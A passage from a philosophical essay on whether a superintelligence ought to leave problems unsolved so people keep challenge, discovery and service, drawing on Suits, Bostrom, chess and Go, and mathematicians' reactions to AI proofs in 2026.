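In the racquetball example, a professional offers help that would make one player better but the game worse, and the player declines. Declining protects the game even though the professional still knows how to play. People would face a similar choice with a superintelligence. If they can protect their games by declining help, a superintelligence can know everything about those games, as long as it accepts their refusal.

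Nguyen thinks much of the value of striving lies in how it feels, as when a climber's movements exactly fit the rock. Hurka (2021), in a reply to him, agrees that such experiences are worth having but doubts that they add as much to the value of games as difficult achievement does. A perfect simulation of climbing could give people most of what climbing offers if Nguyen is right, but if Hurka is right, they have to actually climb the mountain.

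### Living mainly on games

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) recommends that people leave economic life for one of games, friends and family. Danaher thinks work is bad for most workers and getting worse. But machines that could free people from dull jobs would probably also take over science and the relief of suffering, which many people find meaningful. Games would remain because nobody needs their results.

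Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning doesn't make the world better and the players know it. But a trivial game can still give people real friendships, skills and disappointments.

His best argument is about craft. A good furniture-maker cares about doing the job well, but the need to sell furniture often gets in the way, as when the market rewards cheap mass production. If people didn't have to earn a living, they could devote themselves to the skill. This is plausible for chess, but I'm less sure about chairs. A good chair has to be comfortable for somebody to sit on, and a craftsman whose customers all had better chairs at home would lose a useful source of discipline along with the commercial pressure.

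Danaher also anticipates the objection that leaving all the important work to machines would make people's lives worse. He replies that there are many kinds of good life, and that people may not be entitled to the important work anyway. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving yourself and endangering others. The same could be true of medicine. This applies Yudkowsky's view of the cancer cure much more widely, and it counts against having a superintelligence leave problems unsolved.

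Yudkowsky is less enthusiastic about games as a replacement for work. He complains that a computer game is "synthetic work", which suggests that people should have real work instead. But he was writing about a choice between good work and imitation work, and a superintelligence might remove that choice. If machines meet every need, a person who builds a house by hand is also playing a game by Suits's definition, and building the house is as unnecessary as playing a computer game.

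His other complaint, from *Emotional Involvement*, another post in the series, is harder to answer. Yudkowsky rejects a utopia of very good video games, even difficult, novel and sensual ones, because it would divide life into "disconnected episodes with no lasting consequences". You can save the world in a game, but that world is gone when you stop playing.

Hurka's model gives one reason to agree with him, since connected goals are worth more than separate ones. But games can be connected too. Suppose you play ten matches, each worth 17 as in the pyramid above. Separately they are worth 170. If all ten are steps towards a championship, winning it adds a goal with 70 others beneath it. That goal is worth 71, so the total rises to 241. A tennis player's career works roughly like this, and so does a lifetime of learning to make violins. The tennis career has lasting consequences for the player's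 skill, reputation and friendships, though perhaps not for anybody who doesn't care about tennis.

Suits wasn't sure that people would put up with his utopia. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes the ending, in which the inhabitants come to feel that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and then ban the computers. Eventually everyone sees carpentry and science as vital tasks again, and games go back to filling the time between them. Mitchell reads this as an invitation to question the line we draw between work and play. It also shows people who want so much for their work to be needed that they outlaw the alternative. They never lack challenge or novelty, so if their complaint is a good one, the four conditions leave something out.

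### When machines can do your leisure for you

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which human effort serves no practical purpose and people can redesign human nature. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom separates "shallow redundancy", in which machines take everyone's job, from "deep redundancy", in which they also take away much of the point of leisure. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use their free time well could deal with the loss of jobs. But under deep redundancy, you wouldn't need to run to keep fit, because tiny robots could condition your body while you sleep, and you wouldn't need to study Greek to learn it, because an AI could edit it into your brain.

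Even raising children might lose its appeal if an AI could do it better. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you would then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Arena's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's general finding that many activities we think we value for themselves have a large practical component and lose their appeal once our help is no longer useful.

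If you do an activity to get some result, and a machine can give you that result without the activity, you lose that reason for doing it unless the result includes your having done the activity. A machine can give you a runner's heart, legs and good mood, but it can't make it true that you ran the race. Many people have both kinds of reason. If a machine could keep them fit, someone who runs partly for fitness and partly because they love running would have less reason to go out in the rain, but they might still go on a fine morning.

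Deep redundancy would probably end much of what we now call leisure, but it wouldn't end games people play for their own sake, because players already refuse the easy way of getting the result. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that you can hire a helicopter to the top of Everest today, and climbers don't feel that this makes climbing pointless.

### The purposes that survive

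According to the same review, Bostrom gives a series of answers for people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating. If you only want to feel wonderful, technology can make that happen. If you want your happiness to be about something, you could spend your time appreciating art and scientific truths, with a mind improved for the purpose. You might exhaust even these after a very long time, but Bostrom thinks some pleasures don't depend on novelty. His example is the 162,330th cup of tea, which you might drink on your 200th birthday after averaging a little over two cups a day. The number is one more than the number of table legs Peer had carved, presumably as a joke, which works because most people who pity Peer would happily drink the tea.

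People who want difficulty and the possibility of failure can find both in sports and games. Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for goals like those in games, which people or AIs set up to have something to pursue.

Some people also want to make a difference to someone else. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, altering their own mind if necessary to keep the pledge. The climber would then save someone from sadness. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky, and I agree, because the first person could avoid the sadness by not making the pledge. The reviewer's more natural version is a sporting competition that a whole community cares about, such as the World Cup. Fans want their own team to win, and a machine can't score the goals for it. The players' efforts then matter to millions of people without anyone being in danger or leaving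 a problem unsolved.

For people who would call even this artificial, Bostrom suggests ritual and tradition, such as fasting on Yom Kippur, which a robot can't do for you. Similarly, if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a machine that remembered her perfectly would not fulfill her wish. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* describes these as "quiet or subtle values", which more urgent concerns currently drown out. Rituals and traditions don't need open problems, but they also require little skill, so they would do little to satisfy someone who missed being challenged. The reviewer doubts that anything in the book would satisfy people who want to make a unique and interesting contribution that improves many lives, but notes that most of us don't do that now.

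Bostrom also argues that life could be meaningful without being useful. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a solved world couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good, since a solved world would offer more of it to love. He also thinks great pleasure and beauty might make up for any meaning people lost. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning or systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Both objections seem fair, but to show that a solved world could be worth living in, Bostrom needs only one plausible account on which it is, and he gives several.

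### Could machines solve sport?

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer isn't convinced that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. Suppose a computer could read your genes, prescribe the ideal programme and predict exactly how much you could lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the programme most perfectly, and missing one session for a mother's funeral could decide who won gold. If people had robot bodies, the winner might be whoever could afford the best one.

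Such a sport would be dull, but the athletes could change that. They could agree not to look at the forecasts, just as people who record a match avoid hearing the score. They could compete in bodies of the same design, or choose sports in which opponents respond to each other and small accidents can affect the result. A rule against robot legs is no more arbitrary than a rule against carrying a golf ball. The reviewer worries that people would argue endlessly about what counts as an unfair advantage. They probably would, but sports officials already argue about this often.

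The book also briefly mentions zones where people can go without the machines' help, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse may really die. The reviewer likes this idea and asks what should happen if the dying climber begs for rescue. A safe word would solve the problem for climbers who want one. For those who don't, the superintelligence would have to let someone die whom it could easily save. That is far more restraint than most games require, though the superintelligence still wouldn't have to be ignorant of anything, including where the crevasse was.

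### Chess and Go after the machines won

We already know something about how people behave when machines are unbeatable at their favourite game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, four games to one in March 2016.

The popularity of chess shows that an unbeatable machine needn't put people off a game. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These are accounts rather than active players, and the boom owed a lot to the pandemic and to *The Queen's Gambit*, a television series about a chess prodigy. Go hasn't had a similar boom, but its players in Japan and South Korea were already getting older before AlphaGo, so it is hard to tell what difference the program made.

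The system that chess players use to rate each other suggests why. It predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here "gap" is the opponent's rating minus yours. You can expect to score 0.5 against an equal, about 0.24 against someone rated 200 points higher, and about 0.01 against someone rated 800 points higher. The best programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best humans, though the comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mainly by playing each other. Websites match people with opponents of similar strength, so most games are close. The result depends on the players about as much as it did before 1997, and predicting their chances with the formula doesn't spoil the game.

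Machines seem to have improved human play in Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by using a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs had arrived. They also played more moves not previously recorded in the same position, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

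That is encouraging for complex novelty, since the best players in the world evidently still had much to learn. But "better" here means rated higher by a program, and professionals were studying with similar programs. A player could copy a machine's unusual move without understanding it, and the move could still count as both novel and good. The study measures what people played, not what they learned or whether they enjoyed it.

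Some professionals enjoyed Go less after AI surpassed them. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, at 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that after losing to AlphaGo, "I could no longer enjoy the game." His account is credible, but one retirement doesn't show how common the feeling is.

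Nguyen's distinction explains part of Lee's loss. Lee had spent his life trying to be the best Go player, and AlphaGo took that away. Amateurs, who were never the best, can enjoy the struggle as much as ever. But Lee had also thought of Go as an art, and a player could mind a machine's superiority at that without caring about rankings. Keeping AlphaGo secret might have spared his feelings, but it wouldn't have made him the strongest player in the world. If he wanted to be the best and not only to believe he was, DeepMind would have had to leave the program unbuilt. Lee therefore had a reason to want the strong kind of restraint, though it is much less clear that his reason outweighs what everybody else gained.

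Top chess players have complained about preparation. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, objected that professionals were playing large parts of their games from memory after studying openings with computers. He proposed solving this by changing the rules, and worked with DeepMind to test variants of chess, including one without castling, in which players have to start thinking much earlier.

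Chess and Go still give us only partial evidence of what games would be like in a solved world. A program can beat you at chess today, but it can't give you a grandmaster's skill overnight. If it could, more people might question whether practicing was worthwhile.

### How games score on the four ingredients

Different games provide different ingredients. The table gives my rough scores for online chess, mountain climbing and building a wooden boat by hand, assuming a superintelligence could do all three far better than people can.

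| Ingredient | Online chess | Mountain climbing | Building a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High challenge | High, because the website finds equal opponents | High, if the climber picks a suitable route | High, especially the first time |
| Complex novelty | High for years, but lower for players who memorise a machine's moves | Moderate, since routes differ but techniques recur | High at first, then lower unless the designs change |
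| Living by one's own strength | High for competence and control, low for understanding the computer | High for competence and control, moderate for understanding the equipment | High for competence and control, and for understanding if the tools are simple |
| Sensory richness | Low | High | High |

People could reasonably dispute some of these scores, but it would be hard to argue that games as a whole fail on any ingredient. People can also combine games. Someone who played chess in the evenings and spent the summer building a boat would have plenty of all four ingredients, even if a superintelligence had solved chess and knew the best possible shape for a hull.

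Of fun theory's conditions, novelty is the one that games are least certain to meet over very long lives. A game with a simple best strategy offers nothing new once you find it, as most children discover with noughts and crosses. But players can invent new games and change old ones, and a superintelligence could design games to match each person's level of skill. Games designed by a machine can be as new to their players as games that nobody designed.

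The table has no row for helping anyone. Hurka thinks this is a gap, because an activity that achieves something good is better in itself than an equally difficult one that doesn't. We rightly admire Nelson Mandela more than Kasparov. In Suits's utopia, people could play at medicine by doing everything doctors do now, but any patient they cured could have been cured by pushing a button. Hurka still thinks such a world could be better overall than one where people need doctors.

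## Problems left unsolved on purpose: discovery and service

A doctor who has treated people for thirty years could miss being needed, even if Hurka is right that a world with push-button cures would be better overall. Playing at medicine wouldn't make her needed again. A game also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to be the first to discover something, if a machine discovered it years ago. These two wishes make the best case for the strong claim, because a superintelligence can't cure the patient and prove the theorem and also leave them for someone else.

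### Being first

Lederman, the philosopher who has fits of dread about automation, feels both wishes. He grew up thinking of discoveries as life's great prizes and loved the polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogs. Robert Falcon Scott gave up on his motor sledges, hauled his supplies by hand, and arrived a month later to find Amundsen's flag. Scott called the Pole an awful place to have reached "without the reward of priority", and he died on the way back. In 1926, Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship.

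Lederman suspects that thinkers are living through the last years in which people make discoveries. "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again," he writes, so if machines make all the discoveries, nobody will be able to live a discoverer's life. If discovery is valuable in itself, that loss is irreparable.

Lederman would like to believe this but has come to doubt it. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because Fleming saved a great many people and the alien saved none of them. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, and any practical use.

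The example doesn't quite prove that, because Fleming did so much good that losing the title of first discoverer would hardly affect the total, whereas someone who proves a useless theorem has done less good apart from being first. János Bolyai is a closer case. In the 1820s he worked out a geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails. His father sent it to Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of the day, who replied that praising it would be praising himself, since he had reached much the same results years earlier but never published them. Bolyai took this very badly. Yet historians still count him among the founders of non-Euclidean geometry, and Gauss's unpublished results don't seem to make his work any less impressive. People can care a great deal about being first and still lose little else when they learn that they weren't.

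One of Lederman's readers had a more practical answer. He explores deep caves as a hobby because they are among the last places where people can still map something nobody has seen. He might do it full-time if AI made him obsolete as a physicist, though he admitted that this would work only until robots improved.

### Being needed

Lederman thinks that service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself for the person who does it. He takes the idea from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory manager promises that robots will end poverty and free everyone from labour, and his engineer replies that there was "something good in service".

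Fleming's case shows why service is harder to give up than discovery. In Lederman's example, the alien keeps Fleming from being the first to discover penicillin, but people still need his discovery. If the alien had instead landed in 1927 with enough penicillin for everyone, Fleming's discovery a year later would have saved nobody. A superintelligence that met every need would likewise keep him from being first and leave people with no need for his work.

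So Lederman accepts that a world without needed work would have lost something, but he denies that it would be worse overall. One of his reasons is that most work is bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a popular post called "Lying Flat is Justice" about giving up his job, cycling to Tibet and reading philosophy. This is a weak argument against the wish to be needed, since Luo was complaining about a job that left him no time for himself, and machines could take over the bad jobs while people kept the good ones.

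A better reason is that love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for the loss. Lederman adds "self-fashioning", the work of making yourself into a particular person, which no machine can do for you. A commenter thought it hopeless to expect most people to find meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may be worse at this than other people, because they love their jobs so much. Another commenter, four years into retirement, was happy with films, video games and books and wasn't looking for meaning.

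His last reason bears most directly on restraint. The young Karl Marx thought people fully realise their nature only by producing things that others need. Lederman has come to see regret at no longer being needed as "misplaced machismo", and he asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of disease because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". A person can miss being needed without being a narcissist, but asking that other people stay ill so that one can help them is much harder to defend.

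Lederman thinks we could still grieve for needed work while believing that the world was better without it. The comparison is to Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where Lederman's in-laws live. Its dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and dried chestnuts seasoned and boiled, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people drive up too fast to need the names. The old people are sad about this but don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

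He ends the essay still expecting fits of dread. He accepts that people can go on valuing understanding even when a machine has reached it first, but this doesn't console him: "I was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it." He wouldn't know how to be proud of a life devoted to family, art and games. For now the world has plenty of suffering to relieve, and he feels lucky to live while people still have something to do, but he never suggests that machines should leave any of that work for us.

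### Losses that nothing replaces

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, is less convinced that gains elsewhere can compensate for lost work. Danaher and others have argued that people who lose their jobs can find the same goods, or better ones, in hobbies, families and clubs. Scripter agrees that these goods exist and that work needn't be central to a meaningful life, but gives two reasons why they may not make up for what a particular person has lost.

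The first is social. In a society organised around jobs, people who lose theirs also lose their standing and much of their chance to contribute, and taking up the piano doesn't restore either. This fits the German finding that unemployed people became more satisfied when they officially retired.

Scripter's second reason is that meaning comes partly from commitments that people build up over years. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", one that helps give you a reason to go on living. Someone who has made a life out of driving trucks can't suddenly decide to care as much about gardening, even though gardening may be a good source of meaning for other people.

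This is convincing, and it doesn't really contradict Lederman. A widower who remarries may have a happier life than before, but he hasn't got his first wife back. Lederman asks whether the new life, or the new world, is better overall, while Scripter asks whether anything in it replaces what was lost.

But Scripter confines his argument to a period of transition, when some people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. He accepts that people who grow up without jobs may have nothing to lament. So his argument could at most give a superintelligence a reason to go slowly, perhaps by waiting for today's truck drivers to retire. If machines drive more safely than people, even that delay would lead to avoidable deaths. Waiting would do less harm in pure mathematics, where a superintelligence could leave a conjecture alone for twenty years so that the people who had built their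 lives around it could finish their work.

### A preserve of unsolved problems

A superintelligence might go further and permanently reserve some problems for humans, such as unexplored mathematics or unremedied evils. One reader of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* objects that this would defeat its own purpose, because removing a danger isn't practical benevolence if you had to ask the machines to leave it in place, and proving a theorem isn't pioneering science if they had to take care not to spoil it for you.

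For discovery, it helps to separate what the superintelligence knows from what it does when people ask. Suppose a mathematician eventually proves a conjecture that no other person would have proved.

| What the superintelligence does | Is she the first mind to have the proof? | Is she the first person to have it? | If she gives up, do people go without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves it and never tells anyone | No | Yes | Yes |
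| Proves it and tells anyone who asks | No | Only if nobody asks first | No, someone can ask |
| Never tries to prove it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries only if someone asks | Only if nobody asks first | Only if nobody asks first | No, someone can ask |
| Doesn't exist, because nobody built it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a superintelligence proves the conjecture and tells no one, the mathematician is still the first person to know, and people would still have gone without the proof if she had given up. Compared with a superintelligence that never tries, all she loses is being the first mind of any kind to find it. Applied to discovery, the strong claim requires a superintelligence to hold back only to protect that distinction, and the cases of Fleming and Bolyai suggest that being first in this sense isn't worth very much.

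The answers are the same whether a superintelligence chooses not to solve a problem or people choose not to build the machine, although the second may feel less like a favour to mathematicians. In both cases, someone could have had the proof sooner and decided against it. Mathematical problems would now stay open because of a decision, by the machine or by us, which wasn't true before such machines were possible.

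If a superintelligence left problems unsolved on purpose, people might feel differently about solving them. Gangkhar Puensum, in Bhutan, is probably the highest unclimbed mountain, largely because Bhutan bans mountaineering. If the government lifted the ban, the first team to the top would have made a genuine first ascent. But they might feel differently about it if they learned that Bhutan had kept everyone else off the mountain just so that they could be first. A superintelligence that left mathematics alone for our enjoyment would be closer to the second case, because it would be holding back so that we could make the discoveries.

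So the objection seems too strong, because a preserve would still contain real problems that people could be the first to solve. But it holds for anyone who wants to give the world something it couldn't otherwise have had, since in a preserve the world lacks the theorem only because someone decided that it should.

### Tasks that God left to people

Another reader replied that many believers already live like this. They think God could do everything they do, only better, and they find meaning in the tasks they think he chose to leave to them. When they lose their faith, they often still find life meaningful, so this reader expects that we would adapt to a superintelligence too.

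This is a good reply for discovery. A mathematician who believes in an all-knowing God has never expected to be the first mind to have a proof. Paul Erdős, who doubted that God existed, liked to talk about a book in which God keeps the most beautiful proof of every theorem, and joked that God was keeping them to himself. Mathematicians adopted "a proof from the Book" as high praise, which would be odd if believing that somebody already had a proof made finding it pointless.

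But God doesn't answer requests for proofs, and a superintelligence might. Believers are therefore used to something like the first row of the table, where the knower says nothing, so we can learn little from their experience about living with a machine that replies in ten seconds. They also usually suppose that God has his own reasons, which they perhaps can't understand, whereas people who had asked a machine to hold back would know exactly why it was doing so.

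The reply is much weaker for service. Some believers find meaning in caring for the sick, but sickness is also one of the oldest reasons for doubting that a good God exists. A superintelligence that left people ill so that others could nurse them would face the same objection to its goodness, and it couldn't answer that its reasons are beyond human understanding.

### The people who wait for help

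Suppose a child falls into a lake, and a nearby lifeguard stays in her chair so that you can have the experience of saving a life. You swim out and bring the child back. He was in real danger and you saved him, so it seems wrong to say that you only played at benevolence. But if you had known about the lifeguard, you should have shouted to her to go in, because she was faster and anyone who cares about the child wants him rescued more than they want to be the rescuer.

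The invented numbers below illustrate how much harm keeping people needed could do. Suppose a serious illness strikes a million people a year, and a superintelligence could cure each of them within an hour but leaves them to human doctors. Each doctor treats 50 patients a year, patients wait an average of 30 days, and the doctors fail to cure one patient in a hundred.

doctors needed: 1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000

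years of illness from waiting: 1,000,000 × 30 / 365 ≈ 82,000

patients never cured: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

For each year that a doctor is kept needed, other people therefore spend about four years ill, and every two years one patient misses out on a cure. The doctors might find the work deeply meaningful, but that probably wouldn't justify the arrangement to the patients. Yudkowsky's verdict on the cancer cure applies here too.

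The superintelligence could reduce the harm by treating everyone the doctors failed to cure. But with this top-up help, patients would be cured whether or not their doctors were any good, and the doctors' only contribution would be to delay the cure.

For smaller needs, such as everyday care, Lederman suggests that the value of helping each other might outweigh a robot's ability to do it better. That is plausible when the person being helped agrees. A woman who is nervous before her wedding may want her sister with her, even if a machine would be better at calming people down. Her sister is needed, nobody is suffering for the sister's benefit, and the superintelligence hasn't left anything undone that it could have done, because it can't be her sister.

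A task of this kind probably wouldn't satisfy a surgeon who wants to save strangers, and neither would a game. The surgeon would be satisfied only if strangers needed saving. If none do, the surgeon loses something real, but the strangers have a much stronger claim to be safe.

### What happened to mathematics in 2026

In the essay, Lederman writes that his dread doesn't depend on whether machines make people redundant in two years, twenty or two hundred. A University of Texas magazine reprinted those words in April 2026, less than five months before that change came for mathematicians.

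On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Within two weeks, it reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October it released hundreds of papers at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63% of those. On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture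 about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

Many mathematicians were miserable. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal (the highest honour in mathematics) in 2022. He cried on the night of the October release and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz described "enormous grief", though he also felt exhilarated on some days.

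Being first was only part of what they had lost. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), wrote that he didn't expect to "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), in which a mathematician who is excited about AI collected colleagues' reactions, includes one from a PhD student who had been stuck on a lemma, a small step towards a larger result. ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was. Proving a lemma rarely brings fame, so the student probably missed feeling needed more than any prize.

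Others were more hopeful. The Xena blogger recently wrote a post entitled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it" (FLT is Fermat's Last Theorem), but still wakes up excited every morning. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) compares the situation to libraries, where people used to make lucky finds by browsing the shelves. Librarians worried about losing that when articles went online, but Gans, an economist, hasn't been inside a library for decades. All this testimony comes from people who chose to speak or write, so it doesn't show how most mathematicians feel.

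Open problems remain. The October model made no reported progress on more than nine in ten of the problems it attempted, and it used only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on the average result. But many of the remaining problems may be too hard for people as well. Nobody has set them aside for human mathematicians, and a better model could try them again next year.

### Whether mathematicians asked for problems to be left alone

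A few requests came close. In June, a group of researchers proposed rules to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics, according to *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026). In September, 25 Fields Medallists published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) explains that OpenAI's response to the letter led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine senior researchers who advise AI companies without pay.

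The nearest thing to a demand for restraint is in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), which asks the AI labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models".

But they complained that other mathematicians couldn't use those models. They also wanted labs to release any significant results as soon as possible, with readable proofs, proper citations and money to help people understand them. Capucci (2026), who liked the recommendations, took them to mean that labs would help mathematics more by giving everyone fair access to the best models. Thousands of mathematicians could then use the models on their favourite open problems, which might be solved even faster, so AGMAI's request wouldn't preserve unsolved problems.

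OpenAI declined to stop testing its internal models. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October papers, it said the testing was important so that it could build better tools for scientists. It promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, and said it was working to release the model.

OpenAI went further on 26 October, when it announced the Kakeya proof together with results in computer science and physics. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese news report based on interviews by The Verge, says that OpenAI published the mathematics for researchers to interpret as they liked, promised an outside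 group to interpret the computer science, and held back the physics until experts had decided how to release it. Researchers were impressed by the results but annoyed that OpenAI was choosing the experts. AGMAI had asked for the work of understanding to remain "organic and community led".

Withholding the solution to a physics problem does little for a physicist who wanted to solve it herself, because she knows that a machine has beaten her to it and she can't learn anything from the answer. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes doing something similar by accident. After leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, but he never wrote down the proof. He hoped that a younger mathematician would pick it up, but now thinks that by claiming the result he "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".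 If he had kept quiet, the theorem would have been as attractive to others as before, even though he knew how to prove it.

OpenAI's phrase about raw data does leave mathematicians something to do. The topologist William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real product is understanding, and AI has so far been less good at producing that. In the Xena post, the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze gives the example of elliptic curves, which are equations that number theorists rank by how rich their sets of solutions are. When people found a curve of rank 29, they also had a geometric explanation. The newer curves of ranks 30 and 31 came as bare equations, and Scholze said "We didn't *learn* anything really."

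People may still be needed to work out why those equations succeed, but not for long if the machines learn to explain their results. Understanding has an advantage over proof, though, because a machine can at best teach you and can't understand something for you. A mathematician who cares about understanding can therefore flourish alongside a superintelligence that has proved everything. But one who wants to supply the rest of the world with understanding is in the same position as the surgeon.

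Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in late October to discuss the future of their profession. None of the seven main recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) is to leave a problem unsolved. According to the report, the mathematicians wanted departments to reward more kinds of work, protect young researchers and form partnerships with industry in which people still decide the direction of mathematics.

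The mathematicians who come closest to wanting problems reserved for humans are placing limits only on themselves. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics, including Scholze, promise not to publish anything an AI has produced, and some give up AI in their research entirely. Their work will stay as hard as it ever was, and whatever they prove will be their own. But a member who has spent ten years on a conjecture can't stop someone else from asking an AI for the proof.

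## Stronger people and withheld answers

That mathematician could ask a superintelligence to make her cleverer, to help her care less about being first, or to keep quiet about the proof. It could do any of these after proving the conjecture, so none of them requires it to leave a problem unsolved. But she might still not get everything she wanted.

### Making people more capable

According to fun theory, people should grow smarter at a pace they can absorb. This would give them more challenge and novelty, because they could enjoy problems that were once hopelessly hard. But as long as the superintelligence stayed ahead, it could already solve every problem that came within a person's reach, even if that person became a thousand times cleverer.

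To close the gap, people would have to catch up completely. Suppose ten billion people each became as able as one copy of the machine, which runs a trillion copies, and every mind makes discoveries at the same rate:

people's share of discoveries = 10^10 / (10^10 + 10^12) ≈ 1%

If people were completely equal to the machine's copies, they could be first to discoveries again, and each person would be first to as many as each copy. The trillion rival copies wouldn't matter much as long as worthwhile problems didn't run out. But people still wouldn't be needed, because a copy could replace a person who stopped work the same afternoon.

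Getting there would be dangerous. Yudkowsky points out that evolution tested each part of the brain only in combination with the other parts as they are now. His example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which the frontal areas keep roughly their normal size while much of the rest of the brain is smaller. People with it are often extremely sociable and talkative, but some never learn basic arithmetic. He therefore doubts that enlarging the frontal areas alone would produce something better than a human, even though that is part of how our ancestors became human.

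*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes another route, which is to scan a brain, simulate it and improve the software. Researchers could copy the simulated mind and test changes on the copies, but they would still have to find out what makes a mind smarter. Each copy would presumably be a person too, so a failed test could harm someone.

Yudkowsky sees two ways for people to grow. They could experiment on themselves and hope to become wise faster than they went mad, or they could first build a benevolent superintelligence that understood brains well enough to find a safe path. The safer way requires the superintelligence to solve some of the hardest problems in neuroscience before anyone can grow very much.

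Enhancing people also provides only part of what living by your own strength involves. Someone who wakes up with a better brain is more competent, but they didn't earn the improvement and probably don't understand it. If the change is large and sudden, Yudkowsky thinks it may replace them with somebody else. They could avoid both problems by growing slowly and studying each change before making it, but that would leave them far behind the superintelligence for a very long time.

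### Changing what people enjoy

A superintelligence could instead alter the mathematician so that coming second didn't bother her. In *Changing Emotions* (5 January 2009), Yudkowsky argues that such changes are harder than they sound, using the example of a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body. A judo expert would need new reflexes for the new body, and the new brain would have to make sense of memories stored by the old one. A transgender commenter objected that he was assuming biology fixes much more of how men and women behave than anyone has shown. Even if she was right, his general point stands, because emotions are tied to memories and skills, and you can't replace one without affecting the others.

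A superintelligence might be able to overcome the difficulty of changing minds, so difficulty alone is a weak reason to avoid it. Yudkowsky's better reason is that mistakes are hard to notice afterwards: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Someone will complain about a badly laid out garden and dig it up, but if you have given her bad taste in gardens, she will be happy with it. This is a good argument for altering people's surroundings first, because they can judge the results by their existing standards.

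One reader proposed a safety switch that would return you to your old self after you had lived with an altered mind for an hour or a hundred years. You couldn't cancel the switch, and once back you would decide whether to make the change permanent. This would catch many mistakes, but the old self isn't a neutral judge. If the mathematician came back and again longed to be first, that might show only that the switch had restored the old desires.

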